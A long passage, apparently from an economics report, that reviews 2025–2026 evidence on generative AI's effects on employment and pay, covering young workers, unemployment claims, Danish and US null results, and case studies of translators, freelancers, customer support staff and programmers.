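A firm that recruits AI specialists may also be changing in other ways. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of anything that influences both equally. They also found no sign that junior employment at adopters is more sensitive to interest rates. But a firm that over-hired graduates in 2021 could still cut graduate hiring while investing in AI, and their method would count that as an effect of adoption.

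The Stanford study's within-firm comparison has weakened. In August 2025, its estimate was that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by about 12 percent. With the same rules for choosing firms but improved data running to June 2026, the estimated fall is about 5 percent and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth is still around 12 percent. Anyone who believes the effect is real has to explain why it is clearer in the second most exposed fifth than in the most exposed.

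### Layoffs of experienced graduates in California

Evidence on hiring reveals little about whether people who already had jobs have lost them. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) counts new claims for unemployment benefits by the claimant's previous occupation. This is the CAIT tracker that Equitable Growth described. People qualify for benefits only if they have earned enough and lost their job through no fault of their own, so the claims mostly reflect layoffs of established workers.

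Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. The most exposed quarter of occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019. But monthly claims from bachelor's degree holders in exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose in the information and professional services industries, and by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area.

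The 2023 peak came too early to blame mostly on AI, and it coincided with large layoffs at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. The continuing high level is harder to explain without AI, but Hyman and colleagues can't say whether AI caused it, because they don't know which employers adopted AI.

The tracker was tested on six large employers that had publicly attributed job cuts to AI. Unemployment claims jumped in the week of the planned layoffs, especially from exposed occupations, and about 58 percent of the affected workers filed claims within ten weeks. This shows that the tracker can detect mass layoffs, but it doesn't confirm that AI caused them. Frank and colleagues point to "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

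These claimants resemble the people who supplied training data more closely than the missing graduates do. They have degrees, come from exposed occupations and have been employed long enough to qualify for benefits. If AI has put data suppliers out of work, signs of it should appear in records like these. So far, such signs appear in a few groups within one state.

### Who supplied the data and who lost the openings

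Someone who was 25 in June 2026 was 21 when ChatGPT came out, and probably still a student. Unlike older programmers, lawyers and accountants, the workers in the group with the largest measured loss had therefore written almost none of the professional material that the early models learned from. The experts who wrote tasks for *GDPval* had 14 years' experience on average, so most of them were well outside the age group in which employment fell.

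Some young workers may have helped train the AI. Many customer service workers are young, and their employers may have recorded their calls and corrections. Some students had posted code, and a few recent graduates have worked for data companies. Nobody has counted these workers, but they probably account for a small part of the decline.

In the payroll data, the answer therefore differs by generation. If AI caused part of the gap, experienced people's work helped reduce openings for newcomers while the experienced people kept their jobs. Whether firms will train enough newcomers to replace them is a separate problem. This difference also weakens experts' reason for withholding data. The bookkeepers Ana and Ben withheld theirs because sharing it would lower their own pay. A 45-year-old accountant who writes rubrics has seen little evidence so far that experts her age are losing work, and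 the graduates who may find fewer openings as a result have no part in her decision.

The position of experienced workers could change if developers succeed in capturing tacit knowledge, which they are now paying to collect through recordings and rubrics. The first models learned mostly from published text, and experienced workers have done best in occupations where that text leaves out the most knowledge. If the new training data supplies that knowledge, employment in exposed occupations should start to fall for people in their forties too.

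Most workers who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 are now in the next age group. That group will shrink in exposed occupations even if AI is not replacing experienced workers, because firms hired fewer of these workers early in their careers. Employment of workers aged 26 to 30 has grown about 5 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, though the difference is within the margin of error. To find out whether AI is replacing experienced people, researchers would have to follow the same individuals over time or measure how many people in their forties firms hire and dismiss.

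## Studies that find no overall job loss

The 19 percent gap in young workers' employment concerns less than a tenth of the workers in the payroll study. If AI had already cut demand for experts of all ages, their total employment, pay or unemployment should have changed. Several groups of economists have looked for such changes and found none, though some of their studies could have missed a fairly large loss.

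### Danish workers and their chatbots

Denmark has some of the best data because its statistics office can link survey answers to monthly tax records of earnings and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed workers in 11 occupations at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered each round. The occupations included journalists and software developers, whose work has supplied a lot of training material, as well as accountants, legal professionals and office clerks. Using records up to June 2024, they compared the earnings and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT came out.

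Average earnings, hours and hourly wages changed by the same amount in both groups, to within 1 percent. The estimates for single occupations were less precise and generally ruled out only differences above 6 percent, so a 4 percent pay cut for lawyers who used chatbots could have gone undetected. Workplaces with many chatbot users also didn't differ from others in total employment, total wages or staff retention.

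Small time savings explain much of these findings. Users reported saving 2.8 percent of their working hours, while experiments in the same occupations have often found gains above 15 percent. Workers also received only 3 to 7 percent of the gain as higher pay. A worker who saves 2.8 percent of their hours would therefore earn 0.1 to 0.2 percent more, which is far too little to detect.

A later version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), follows workers for two years after ChatGPT's release and rules out effects larger than 2 percent. Some users had moved to better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few to raise average earnings. Employers had also created new tasks, such as checking AI output. An updated summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* adds that the result holds for intensive users and early-career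 jobs.

Comparing users with non-users can't reveal a loss that affects both equally. If small businesses start doing their own accounts with a chatbot, accountants lose clients whether or not they use one themselves, so the difference between the two groups stays at zero. The Danish records are good evidence that using AI hasn't reduced experts' pay or hours so far, but weaker evidence about demand for a whole occupation.

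### Unemployment and employment in the United States

American researchers usually compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones, which avoids that problem. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) did this in 2026 with unemployment data from the government's monthly household survey. According to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of experts out of work, unemployment should have risen clearly more among the most exposed workers.

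But exposed workers usually start with lower unemployment. If their rate started at 2 percent and the other group's at 5 percent, the risk of unemployment rose by 39 percent for exposed workers and by 17 percent for the others. The household survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job are in neither group, although newcomers are the people most likely to have lost openings.

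The Budget Lab at Yale University published an update of its analysis on 14 October 2026. The update found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. It also found no clear link between AI's arrival and the mix of occupations in the economy.

Employers mostly report no overall job loss either. SIEPR cites Census Bureau data in which only 5 percent of firms report any effect of AI on their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 percent of executives said AI hadn't yet changed their headcount or productivity. Another study found that employment at firms that bought AI for their staff grew by 10 percent over the next two years. AI may not have caused this growth, because growing firms are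 probably more likely to buy it. Some of the growth may also have come from competitors, who then needed fewer people.

Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates, the group in which job losses seemed most likely. They used the same household survey to measure unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no significant rise in unemployment in any of the comparisons.

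The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. When Fairlie and Wu included these "sidelined" graduates, the rate was nearly two points higher but still did not rise significantly in 2026.

### Losses outside the unemployment figures

A test for a jump in unemployment in 2026 can miss a slow rise. According to SIEPR, unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that choosing a base year is difficult, especially because the pandemic distorted earlier years.

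Graduates can also do worse without becoming unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper published in the same month as Fairlie and Wu's, compares new graduates by college major. Among those with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. An accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, and one who returns to university for a master's drops out of Fairlie and Wu's sample. Both studies could therefore be right.

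A study can also miss job losses when displaced graduates take jobs from people in the comparison group. Suppose a town has 100 young graduates and 100 young people without degrees, with 8 unemployed in each group. AI then removes six graduate jobs. Three of the graduates stay unemployed, and the other three take shop jobs that people without degrees would have had. Each group now has 11 unemployed, so comparing the groups shows no effect, although six jobs are gone.

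The Economic Policy Institute concludes that AI is probably not driving the past three years' rise in unemployment among young workers, because unemployment has risen both for those with degrees and for those without. A slow economy is the most likely explanation, since it would hurt both groups. But unemployment could also rise in both groups if graduates displaced by AI crowded into other jobs, and the Census paper's finding of a move to lower-paying industries suggests some crowding.

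In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of Claude use to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations with the most use, but employment showed no detectable change. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding wages down.

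Their detailed results fit that explanation poorly. The bottom quarter of earners lost 10.7 percent and service workers lost 24.3 percent, while top earners showed no significant effect. Low-paid service workers got unusually large raises during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, and the end of that boom seems a likelier cause of these losses than Claude. The study found another null result for the better-paid experts who supplied most of the training data.

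### How much job loss the null results allow

A null result is informative only if the study would have noticed a loss of a plausible size. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, tested this for several American comparisons, in four steps:

1. They take the difference in employment growth between exposed and unexposed occupations, with its margin of error.
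2. They estimate how much more of their working time people in the exposed occupations spend using AI. In national surveys, American workers used generative AI for 4.1 percent of their hours in late 2024 and 6.3 percent in mid-2026. Meng and Chen divide these hours among occupations in proportion to observed exposure, the score based on Claude use.
3. They work out how far employment would have fallen if employers had cut labour by exactly the time that workers saved. Workers report saving about 36 hours for every 100 they spend using AI, so employment would fall by 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of working time done with AI.
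4. They check whether the margin of error includes a fall of that size.

Meng and Chen call the third step "full conversion". It matches the earlier demand formula with a price elasticity of zero, where clients don't buy more briefs when briefs get cheaper. It isn't a forecast, and it isn't an upper limit on job losses either, since firms could cut more jobs than AI makes unnecessary.

They redid two published comparisons this way, the Budget Lab's and one by Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study.

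| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Employment in exposed occupations, relative to unexposed ones | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| Margin of error | −4.9% to +7.9% | −4.8% to +6.5% |
| Change under full conversion | About −4.5% | About −3.7% |
| Largest fall the data allow, per 1% of working time done with AI | 0.39% | 0.45% |
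| The same under full conversion | 0.36% | 0.35% |

In both cases, the margin of error is wide enough that AI may have eliminated no jobs, or employers may have cut one job for every job's worth of time it saved. By mid-2026, workers reported saving 2.2 percent of their hours, which on roughly 160 million American jobs would be about 3.5 million jobs' worth of time.

The Budget Lab comparison almost rules out full conversion. When Meng and Chen removed the pre-pandemic trend, the largest fall the data allow shrank to 0.38 percent, just above the 0.36 percent that full conversion would produce. An earlier version of that calculation did rule out full conversion, but it used only 499 random resamplings of the data, and the result did not hold with almost two million.

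Meng and Chen also ran the Budget Lab comparison on the years 2015 to 2019, when generative AI couldn't have affected employment. The margin of error was about as wide, from −4.9 to +6.3 percent. Occupations grow and shrink for so many reasons that a gap of a few points is hard to attribute to any one of them.

The third comparison, across 686 occupations in a government survey of employers, is less precise and can't rule out a fall 1.5 to 1.8 times as large as full conversion would cause.

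These results depend heavily on the second step, because Claude's records don't include how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI. When Meng and Chen compared 22 broad groups of occupations, reported AI hours rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as they had assumed. If that holds for single occupations, full conversion would have produced a gap of only about 1 percent, too small for either comparison to detect. They also made several of their choices after seeing the results, which is another reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

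According to the study of Danish records, the share of workers using chatbots was about 35 percentage points higher at workplaces that encouraged them. If these extra users saved 2.8 percent of their time, as the average user did, the workplaces needed about 1 percent less labour. The records rule out a loss of young workers' jobs larger than 0.36 percent of the workforce, so at most about a third of the saved time led to fewer jobs for young workers. Young people's employment has also fallen in Denmark, but the fall isn't concentrated at workplaces that encourage chatbots. This is fairly good evidence that Danish employers didn't replace beginners as soon as their staff started using AI.

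Both countries' results date from a period when experts used AI lightly. On average, they did at least 94 percent of their work without it, so AI had saved little of their time, which limited how many of them a firm could replace even if it wanted to.

### Slower hiring

The American job market as a whole has low unemployment and very little hiring. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026 and that the unemployment rate was 4.2 percent. Unemployment can stay low despite little hiring when employers dismiss few people and few new people start looking for work.

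*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, Axios, 23 November 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

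The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a research organisation that studies careers, and RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the former governor of Indiana Eric Holcomb. RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on training and other help for workers displaced by AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). RAISE US therefore has some reason to present the problem as large, though that doesn't make the employment figures wrong.

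The researchers don't estimate how much of the 1.5 million is due to AI, and they caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it. The report's subtitle is more definite, describing how AI "is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

Much also depends on the trend used for comparison. A shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs is 4.5 percent after about seven years, which would result from growth only two-thirds of a percentage point slower each year than from 2005 to 2019. An ageing workforce could account for part of that slowdown. The end of the hiring boom is a weaker explanation, because firms that had hired too many people would return to the trend, and they are now well below it.

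The estimate is consistent with the null results, because unemployment comparisons mostly miss people who were never hired, and a 4.5 percent shortfall is about as large as the losses that the two American employment comparisons couldn't rule out. But it can't show that AI caused the shortfall. Job advertisements provide more specific evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed.

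### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Company announcements seem to be more direct evidence. SIEPR's brief cites a June 2026 report in Outlook Business that AI had become the top reason employers give for job cuts.

Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Brookings noted in a 2026 review of the research that a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for layoffs than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Investors who keep asking how a company uses AI add to the temptation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a convenient excuse. Both men have money in AI, though, and would rather the public didn't blame it for unemployment.

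AI sometimes causes layoffs without replacing the workers. SIEPR notes that some companies seem to have cut staff to free up cash for investment in AI. A programmer laid off so her employer can pay for data centres loses her job because of AI, but the layoff doesn't depend on AI being trained on her code or being able to do her work.

Announcements can also understate AI's effect on jobs. Human resources executives told researchers that AI more often leads companies to merge roles or avoid hiring than to dismiss workers. Companies rarely announce a decision not to replace someone who leaves, such as an accountant who retires.

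Surveys of workers have similar gaps. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned the survey, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), which reports the results.

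Three percent of 160 million workers would be nearly five million people. American employers dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so that would be about 7 percent of all dismissals over the period. Most people also have to guess why they lost a job. A graduate who applied for a post that a firm had quietly decided not to fill would answer no, and so would an expert whose pay had stopped rising.

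### Whether claims of harm are premature

Brookings concludes that claims about harm to particular groups of workers are premature. Results depend on which exposure score is used, and remote work, pandemic hiring, tariffs or a reliance on immigrant workers could also explain why exposed occupations differ from others. Researchers and journalists may also read the data pessimistically because AI, unlike factory robots, puts their own jobs at risk. Over the past three years, the mix of occupations has changed about as fast as it did after office computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

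This is a good reason not to attribute the whole 19 percent gap to AI, but a much weaker reason to expect no harm. Brookings also argues that a technology's lasting effects take years to appear in employment data. If so, a null result from 2024 or 2026 was likely, whatever happens later.

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the size and speed of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. The main argument for acting early is that job losses would show up late in aggregate data. For a study as precise as Meng and Chen's version of the Budget Lab comparison, a gap would have to reach about 9 percent before the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting it, which is twice the gap that full conversion would have caused by early 2026.

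Suppose AI leads firms in the earlier city of 1,000 lawyers to hire 60 graduates a year instead of 80. New hires would fall by a quarter in the first year, but the number of lawyers would not be down 9 percent until the sixth, after firms had turned away more than 100 graduates. Hiring records are therefore a better early warning than total employment, though hiring also falls whenever the economy slows.

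The strength of evidence needed depends on the policy it would justify. Longer unemployment benefits or paid retraining would also help people who lost their jobs for other reasons, so little would be wasted if AI turns out not to be causing job losses. Restricting AI in the workplace would be a much bigger mistake if the null results are right, and it needs better evidence than anyone has now.

Job losses in some occupations may never be visible in national figures. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Berger (2026) expects many separate disruptions to individual roles, not mass unemployment. He expects these disruptions, some of them rapid, to be spread over years and probably decades, and to lower wages for many of those affected even if total employment hardly changes. An occupation of 80,000 people could lose half its jobs and raise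 national unemployment by only about 0.02 percentage points.

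## What happened in occupations whose work trained the models

Losses that barely show up in national figures can still be visible in a single occupation. This section covers translators, freelance writers and designers, customer support workers, programmers and radiologists, who have all supplied a lot of training material. For each group, it covers what they supplied, what AI now does, what has happened to their jobs and pay, and what besides AI could explain those changes.

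### Translators

Translators produced the same text in two languages, which was convenient for training translation systems. Google Translate, launched in 2006, learned from vast amounts of this bilingual text, according to the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Early systems of this kind lined up the sentences in each pair of texts and counted how often a phrase in one language appeared opposite a phrase in the other. If "breach of contract" appeared opposite the same French phrase in 900 of 1,000 cases, the program would normally choose that phrase.

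Google first used the transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, for translation in 2017. Translators had been competing with this technology for more than five years when most office workers first heard of it (Understanding AI, *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*).

AI now often writes the first draft of a translation. Agencies send the draft to freelancers to correct, which the trade calls post-editing, and pay them much less than for translating from scratch. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* gives the example of Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech. One large agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and now offers $1.50, so a 40-minute episode that paid $200 now pays $60. If an episode used to take him eight hours, he now has to finish it in less than two and a half to earn as much per hour.

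Checking a machine translation properly isn't much faster than translating from scratch. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, has to read the original and the machine translation side by side, and finds this two or three times harder than translating. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled people take their place. Some companies have begun publishing machine translations without a human check.

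Official American figures show that employment of interpreters and translators has fallen since 2023, almost entirely among the self-employed. The 2023 figures come from the trade news site Slator, and the 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The last two columns are the totals multiplied by the published percentages.

| Year | Interpreters and translators | Share self-employed | Self-employed | Employees |
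|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78,300 | 32% | 25,100 | 53,200 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 28% | 20,700 | 53,200 |

The two totals come from different editions of the official forecasts, so they may not be perfectly comparable. But the pattern fits what the freelancers describe.

Before 2023 the occupation was growing, from 68,200 jobs in 2016, though perhaps more slowly than it would have without machine translation. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app, and found that employment of translators did worse where people used Google Translate more. Frey estimates that by 2023 there were about 28,000 fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. The profession had 78,300 jobs instead of about 106,000, so it was roughly a quarter smaller than it might have been. Most of the missing jobs were never created,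 so few translators would have lost one.

Places where many people use Google Translate may differ from others in ways that also affect translators. To account for this, the researchers used a statistical technique that relies on an outside influence on Google Translate use, and they checked cases where they expected no effect. The national total is less certain than the local pattern because translators can work from anywhere. Some of the jobs missing in one city may have moved to another, in which case adding up the local losses would overstate the national total.

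Employees' pay has held up better than freelancers' rates. Median pay for interpreters and translators was $60,170 in 2025, about 18 percent above the median for all workers. In 2016 it was 25 percent above, according to figures Slator collected. But the Financial Times reports that translators' typical wages have fallen below the average for the whole economy. Both can be true if the Financial Times used the mean as its average, since high earners pull the mean up. Neither measure includes the self-employed, whose rates have fallen most.

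The official count combines translators, who work with written text, and interpreters, who work with speech. Hospitals and schools employ many interpreters, and most states require certification to interpret in court. If the number of interpreters has grown, the number of translators has fallen by more than the total shows.

The other main explanation is competition from abroad. An agency that finds its translators online can hire in countries where $1.50 a minute is a better wage, which would lower rates and American employment even if software had not improved. But it would not explain why agencies cut their rates when they switched to post-editing.

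Customers have not spent much more on translation as it has become cheaper. Frey reports that the industry's US revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Consumer prices rose by about 18 percent over those years, so revenue fell slightly after inflation. People translate far more text than they used to, but much of the extra translation is free and provides no paid work.

### Freelance writers and designers

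Freelance writers and designers, often working for paying clients, produced articles, advertisements and illustrations that AI developers could collect from the web. A business that used to hire someone to write a product description or draw an icon can now get a usable version from an AI system in a minute.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers who had each won at least one contract in 2022 on Upwork, a website where clients hire for short contracts. The data cover 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They gave each field of work its 2023 exposure score, counting only tasks that a chatbot could speed up without extra software. Legal translation scored 0.8, accounting 0.2 and photography 0.02.

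After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed fields fell by 7 percent relative to fields with no exposure. In the last year of the data, the gap was almost 10 percent. The average freelancer works in a field about a third as exposed as translation, so the average loss was closer to 2 or 3 percent.

Siddiq and Zhang also studied what helps a freelancer get hired. They built a model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer wins, based on four parts of the profile: self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate. They then used Shapley values to measure how much each part contributes to the prediction.

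Suppose the model predicts two contracts for a freelancer when given no information about her, five when given only her reputation, four when given only her credentials, and six when given both. Reputation adds three contracts when it is included first and two when it is included second, so its contribution is the average, 2.5. Credentials add two when included first and one when included second, for an average of 1.5. The two contributions add up to the four-contract increase from two to six.

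In the most exposed fields, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation to predicted demand fell by the equivalent of 7.8 percent of contracts, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that these numbers largely restate the 7 percent loss of contracts, because the contributions must add up to predicted demand. The breakdown does show that the loss was spread evenly across all three kinds of evidence of skill and did not extend to price.

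Another of their tests is more convincing. Before ChatGPT, the half of freelancers with the strongest profiles won more work than the other half. After its release, their lead shrank by 6 percent in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed fields, and by 10 percent in the last year. Work also shifted from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones by about 8 percent in the last year, but over the whole period the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

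Experienced freelancers have lost part of their advantage on Upwork, while in the payroll records of salaried workers, beginners have lost ground. One likely reason is that an Upwork client buys a finished piece of work. If a cheap freelancer with a chatbot can produce a good enough article, the client has little reason to pay for 15 years of experience. An employer also pays senior staff to know the customers and decide what needs writing.

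These estimates may be too low. The data include only people who still had a profile in March 2026, so anyone who had given up and closed their account is missing. The scores also cover only text. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, branding and logo design has a score of zero, which puts designers in the comparison group even though image generators can do some of their work. If designers lost contracts too, the gap between writers and the comparison group understates what writers lost. The study also can't show what happened to designers.

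Earlier research covers designers better. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found large falls in advertisements for writing, coding and image creation on freelance platforms. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost work and earnings soon after the new tools came out, and that top freelancers lost more. Another early study found that demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for machine-learning work held steady or grew. These losses are much larger than those Siddiq and Zhang found, partly because the studies used different measures, such as advertisements posted instead of contracts won per person.

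Spending records show an even steeper fall. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data on firms that bought work through freelance websites in both of the first two quarters of 2022. The data come from Ramp, the payments company where Stevens works.

| Share of the firms' total spending | Late 2021 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance websites | 0.66% | 0.14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% |

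More than half of the firms that had paid for freelancers in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

Stevens estimated how much AI spending replaced each dollar of freelance spending by comparing firms according to how heavily they had relied on freelancers. At the firms that had relied on them most, AI spending rose by 3 cents for every dollar cut from freelance spending. At the next group down it rose by 30 cents, and he thinks the true figure lies in between. The 3-cent figure is itself uncertain, because the changes he reports behind it, a fall of 15 percentage points for freelancers and a rise of 0.8 points for AI, work out to about 5 cents.

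The bigger problem is how Stevens chose the firms. A company that spends three-quarters of its money on freelancers in one quarter is probably in the middle of an unusually large project. When the project ends, the company's freelance spending falls whether or not it has bought AI. Stevens found that these firms' freelance spending was higher in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, which suggests it was falling before ChatGPT existed. He also counted only two AI suppliers, and no engineers hired to make the AI useful. AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as freelancers' share fell, so most of the AI budget must have gone to something other than replacing freelancers.

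Siddiq and Zhang avoid this problem by comparing freelancers on the same website, which cancels out anything that hurts the whole site. It also cancels out any effect of AI that all fields share, so the loss to exposed freelancers is probably larger than the 7 percent they estimate, though far smaller than the drop of nearly 80 percent in Ramp's figures.

### Customer support

Support workers supply training data without extra work, because their employers already record what they write to customers. The best-known case comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied a large American software firm whose support staff, most of them in the Philippines, helped small businesses by chat. An AI company trained an assistant on the staff's past chats, labelled with how long each took and whether it solved the problem. It also marked the chats of workers the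 firm considered top performers, so that the assistant would learn to sound like them.

The assistant suggests replies, which workers can send, edit or ignore. The firm introduced it in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, which let the researchers compare workers who had it with those who did not yet have it. The data cover 5,172 workers and three million chats.

With the assistant, workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and newest workers improved by around 30 percent, and those with two months' experience did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have the assistant. The best workers became slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. The assistant had been trained on their work, so it helped their colleagues learn but showed them little they didn't already know.

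Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found the same pattern in a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, whose assistant had also learned from past service chats. Weaker workers gained most. Ratings for the top fifth fell, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These workers handle several chats at once, and they took longer to return to a waiting customer when they used the assistant. On average, customers rated the service higher but were no less likely to return with the same problem.

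Nothing in the American study suggests that the firm paid its top workers for the chats that trained the AI. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for speed and for problems solved. Managers estimated that the bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. The researchers had no data on individual pay, and they raise the question of whether firms should compensate workers for training data. If the bonus targets stayed the same, a top agent earned about what she had before. If managers raised the targets once beginners could reach them, she lost money by teaching the AI. She also lost some bargaining power, like the bookkeepers Ana and Ben, because the firm could now get more out of an inexperienced replacement.

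A firm whose workers solve 15 percent more problems per hour needs 13 percent fewer hours to solve the same number. The number of problems probably doesn't grow much, because customers don't contact support more often when it becomes cheaper for the company. The firm could also shrink its staff quickly without dismissals. By industry estimates, about 60 percent of contact-centre workers leave each year, or 5 percent a month, so a firm that stopped hiring would be 13 percent smaller within three months. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could not observe whether the firm they studied shrank its staff this way, but they found that fewer of the newer workers quit after the assistant arrived.

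The United States had 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025, with median pay of $21.53 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. The bureau expects 141,800 fewer by 2035 as companies automate more of the work. Its earlier figure for 2024, given in Wagedex's *Career Outlook*, was 2,814,000. The difference of 148,000 in one year is slightly larger than the decline forecast for the next ten. Part of it may come from a revised method or new survey data, but if most of it is real, the forecast is much too optimistic.

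AI isn't the only cause. Companies were moving customers to apps and self-service pages long before ChatGPT, and the bureau cites this shift as a reason for the expected decline. Companies were also moving support work abroad, as the software firm had done. If AI has replaced support staff in Manila, those job losses won't appear in American statistics.

### Programmers

Programmers supplied the models with code, tests, and answers on sites such as Stack Overflow, where other programmers vote for the answers that work. AI now writes a great deal of code. The Financial Times reports that experienced developers spend little or no time typing code and more time coordinating between teams and deciding what to build.

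Software developers and computer programmers do overlapping work, but official statistics count them separately. Developers work out what a program should do and design it, and programmers turn the design into code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* counted 121,200 programmers in 2024 and forecast a 6 percent decline by 2034, partly because companies will use AI for repetitive coding. The bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* counted 1.7 million developers in 2025 and forecast 10 percent growth by 2035.

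If both forecasts are right, the economy will gain about 175,000 developers and lose about 7,000 programmers. Some of the loss of programmers is only a change of job title, because the bureau expects developers to take over some of their more skilled tasks. This matters for studies that use the exposure scores, in which programmers rank first, because a fall in the number of programmers may partly be a fall in the use of the title.

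Developers are still very well paid, but their pay is growing more slowly than other people's.

| Median annual pay | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | $59,940 | $60,170 | +0.4% |
| Computer programmers | $98,670 | $100,390 | +1.7% |
| Software developers and testers | $131,450 | $134,040 | +2.0% |
| All occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% |

One year's figures are weak evidence, and the technology industry was also under other pressures, such as the end of its pandemic hiring boom. Median pay can also fall because more low-paid people join an occupation.

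Two studies from 2026 help explain why so much AI-written code hasn't yet led to fewer developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers whose employer had told them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer submitted did double, and the share that colleagues had to undo did not rise. But a code change is only a step towards a product, and research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 percent and the number of software releases by only 30 percent. Software downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), which describes the research.

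One possible explanation is that writing code was never the slowest part of a developer's job. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and find out why a customer's system crashes, and companies need developers as long as those steps take people's time. On this reading, developers are like a lawyer whose drafting is automated but who still has to see clients.

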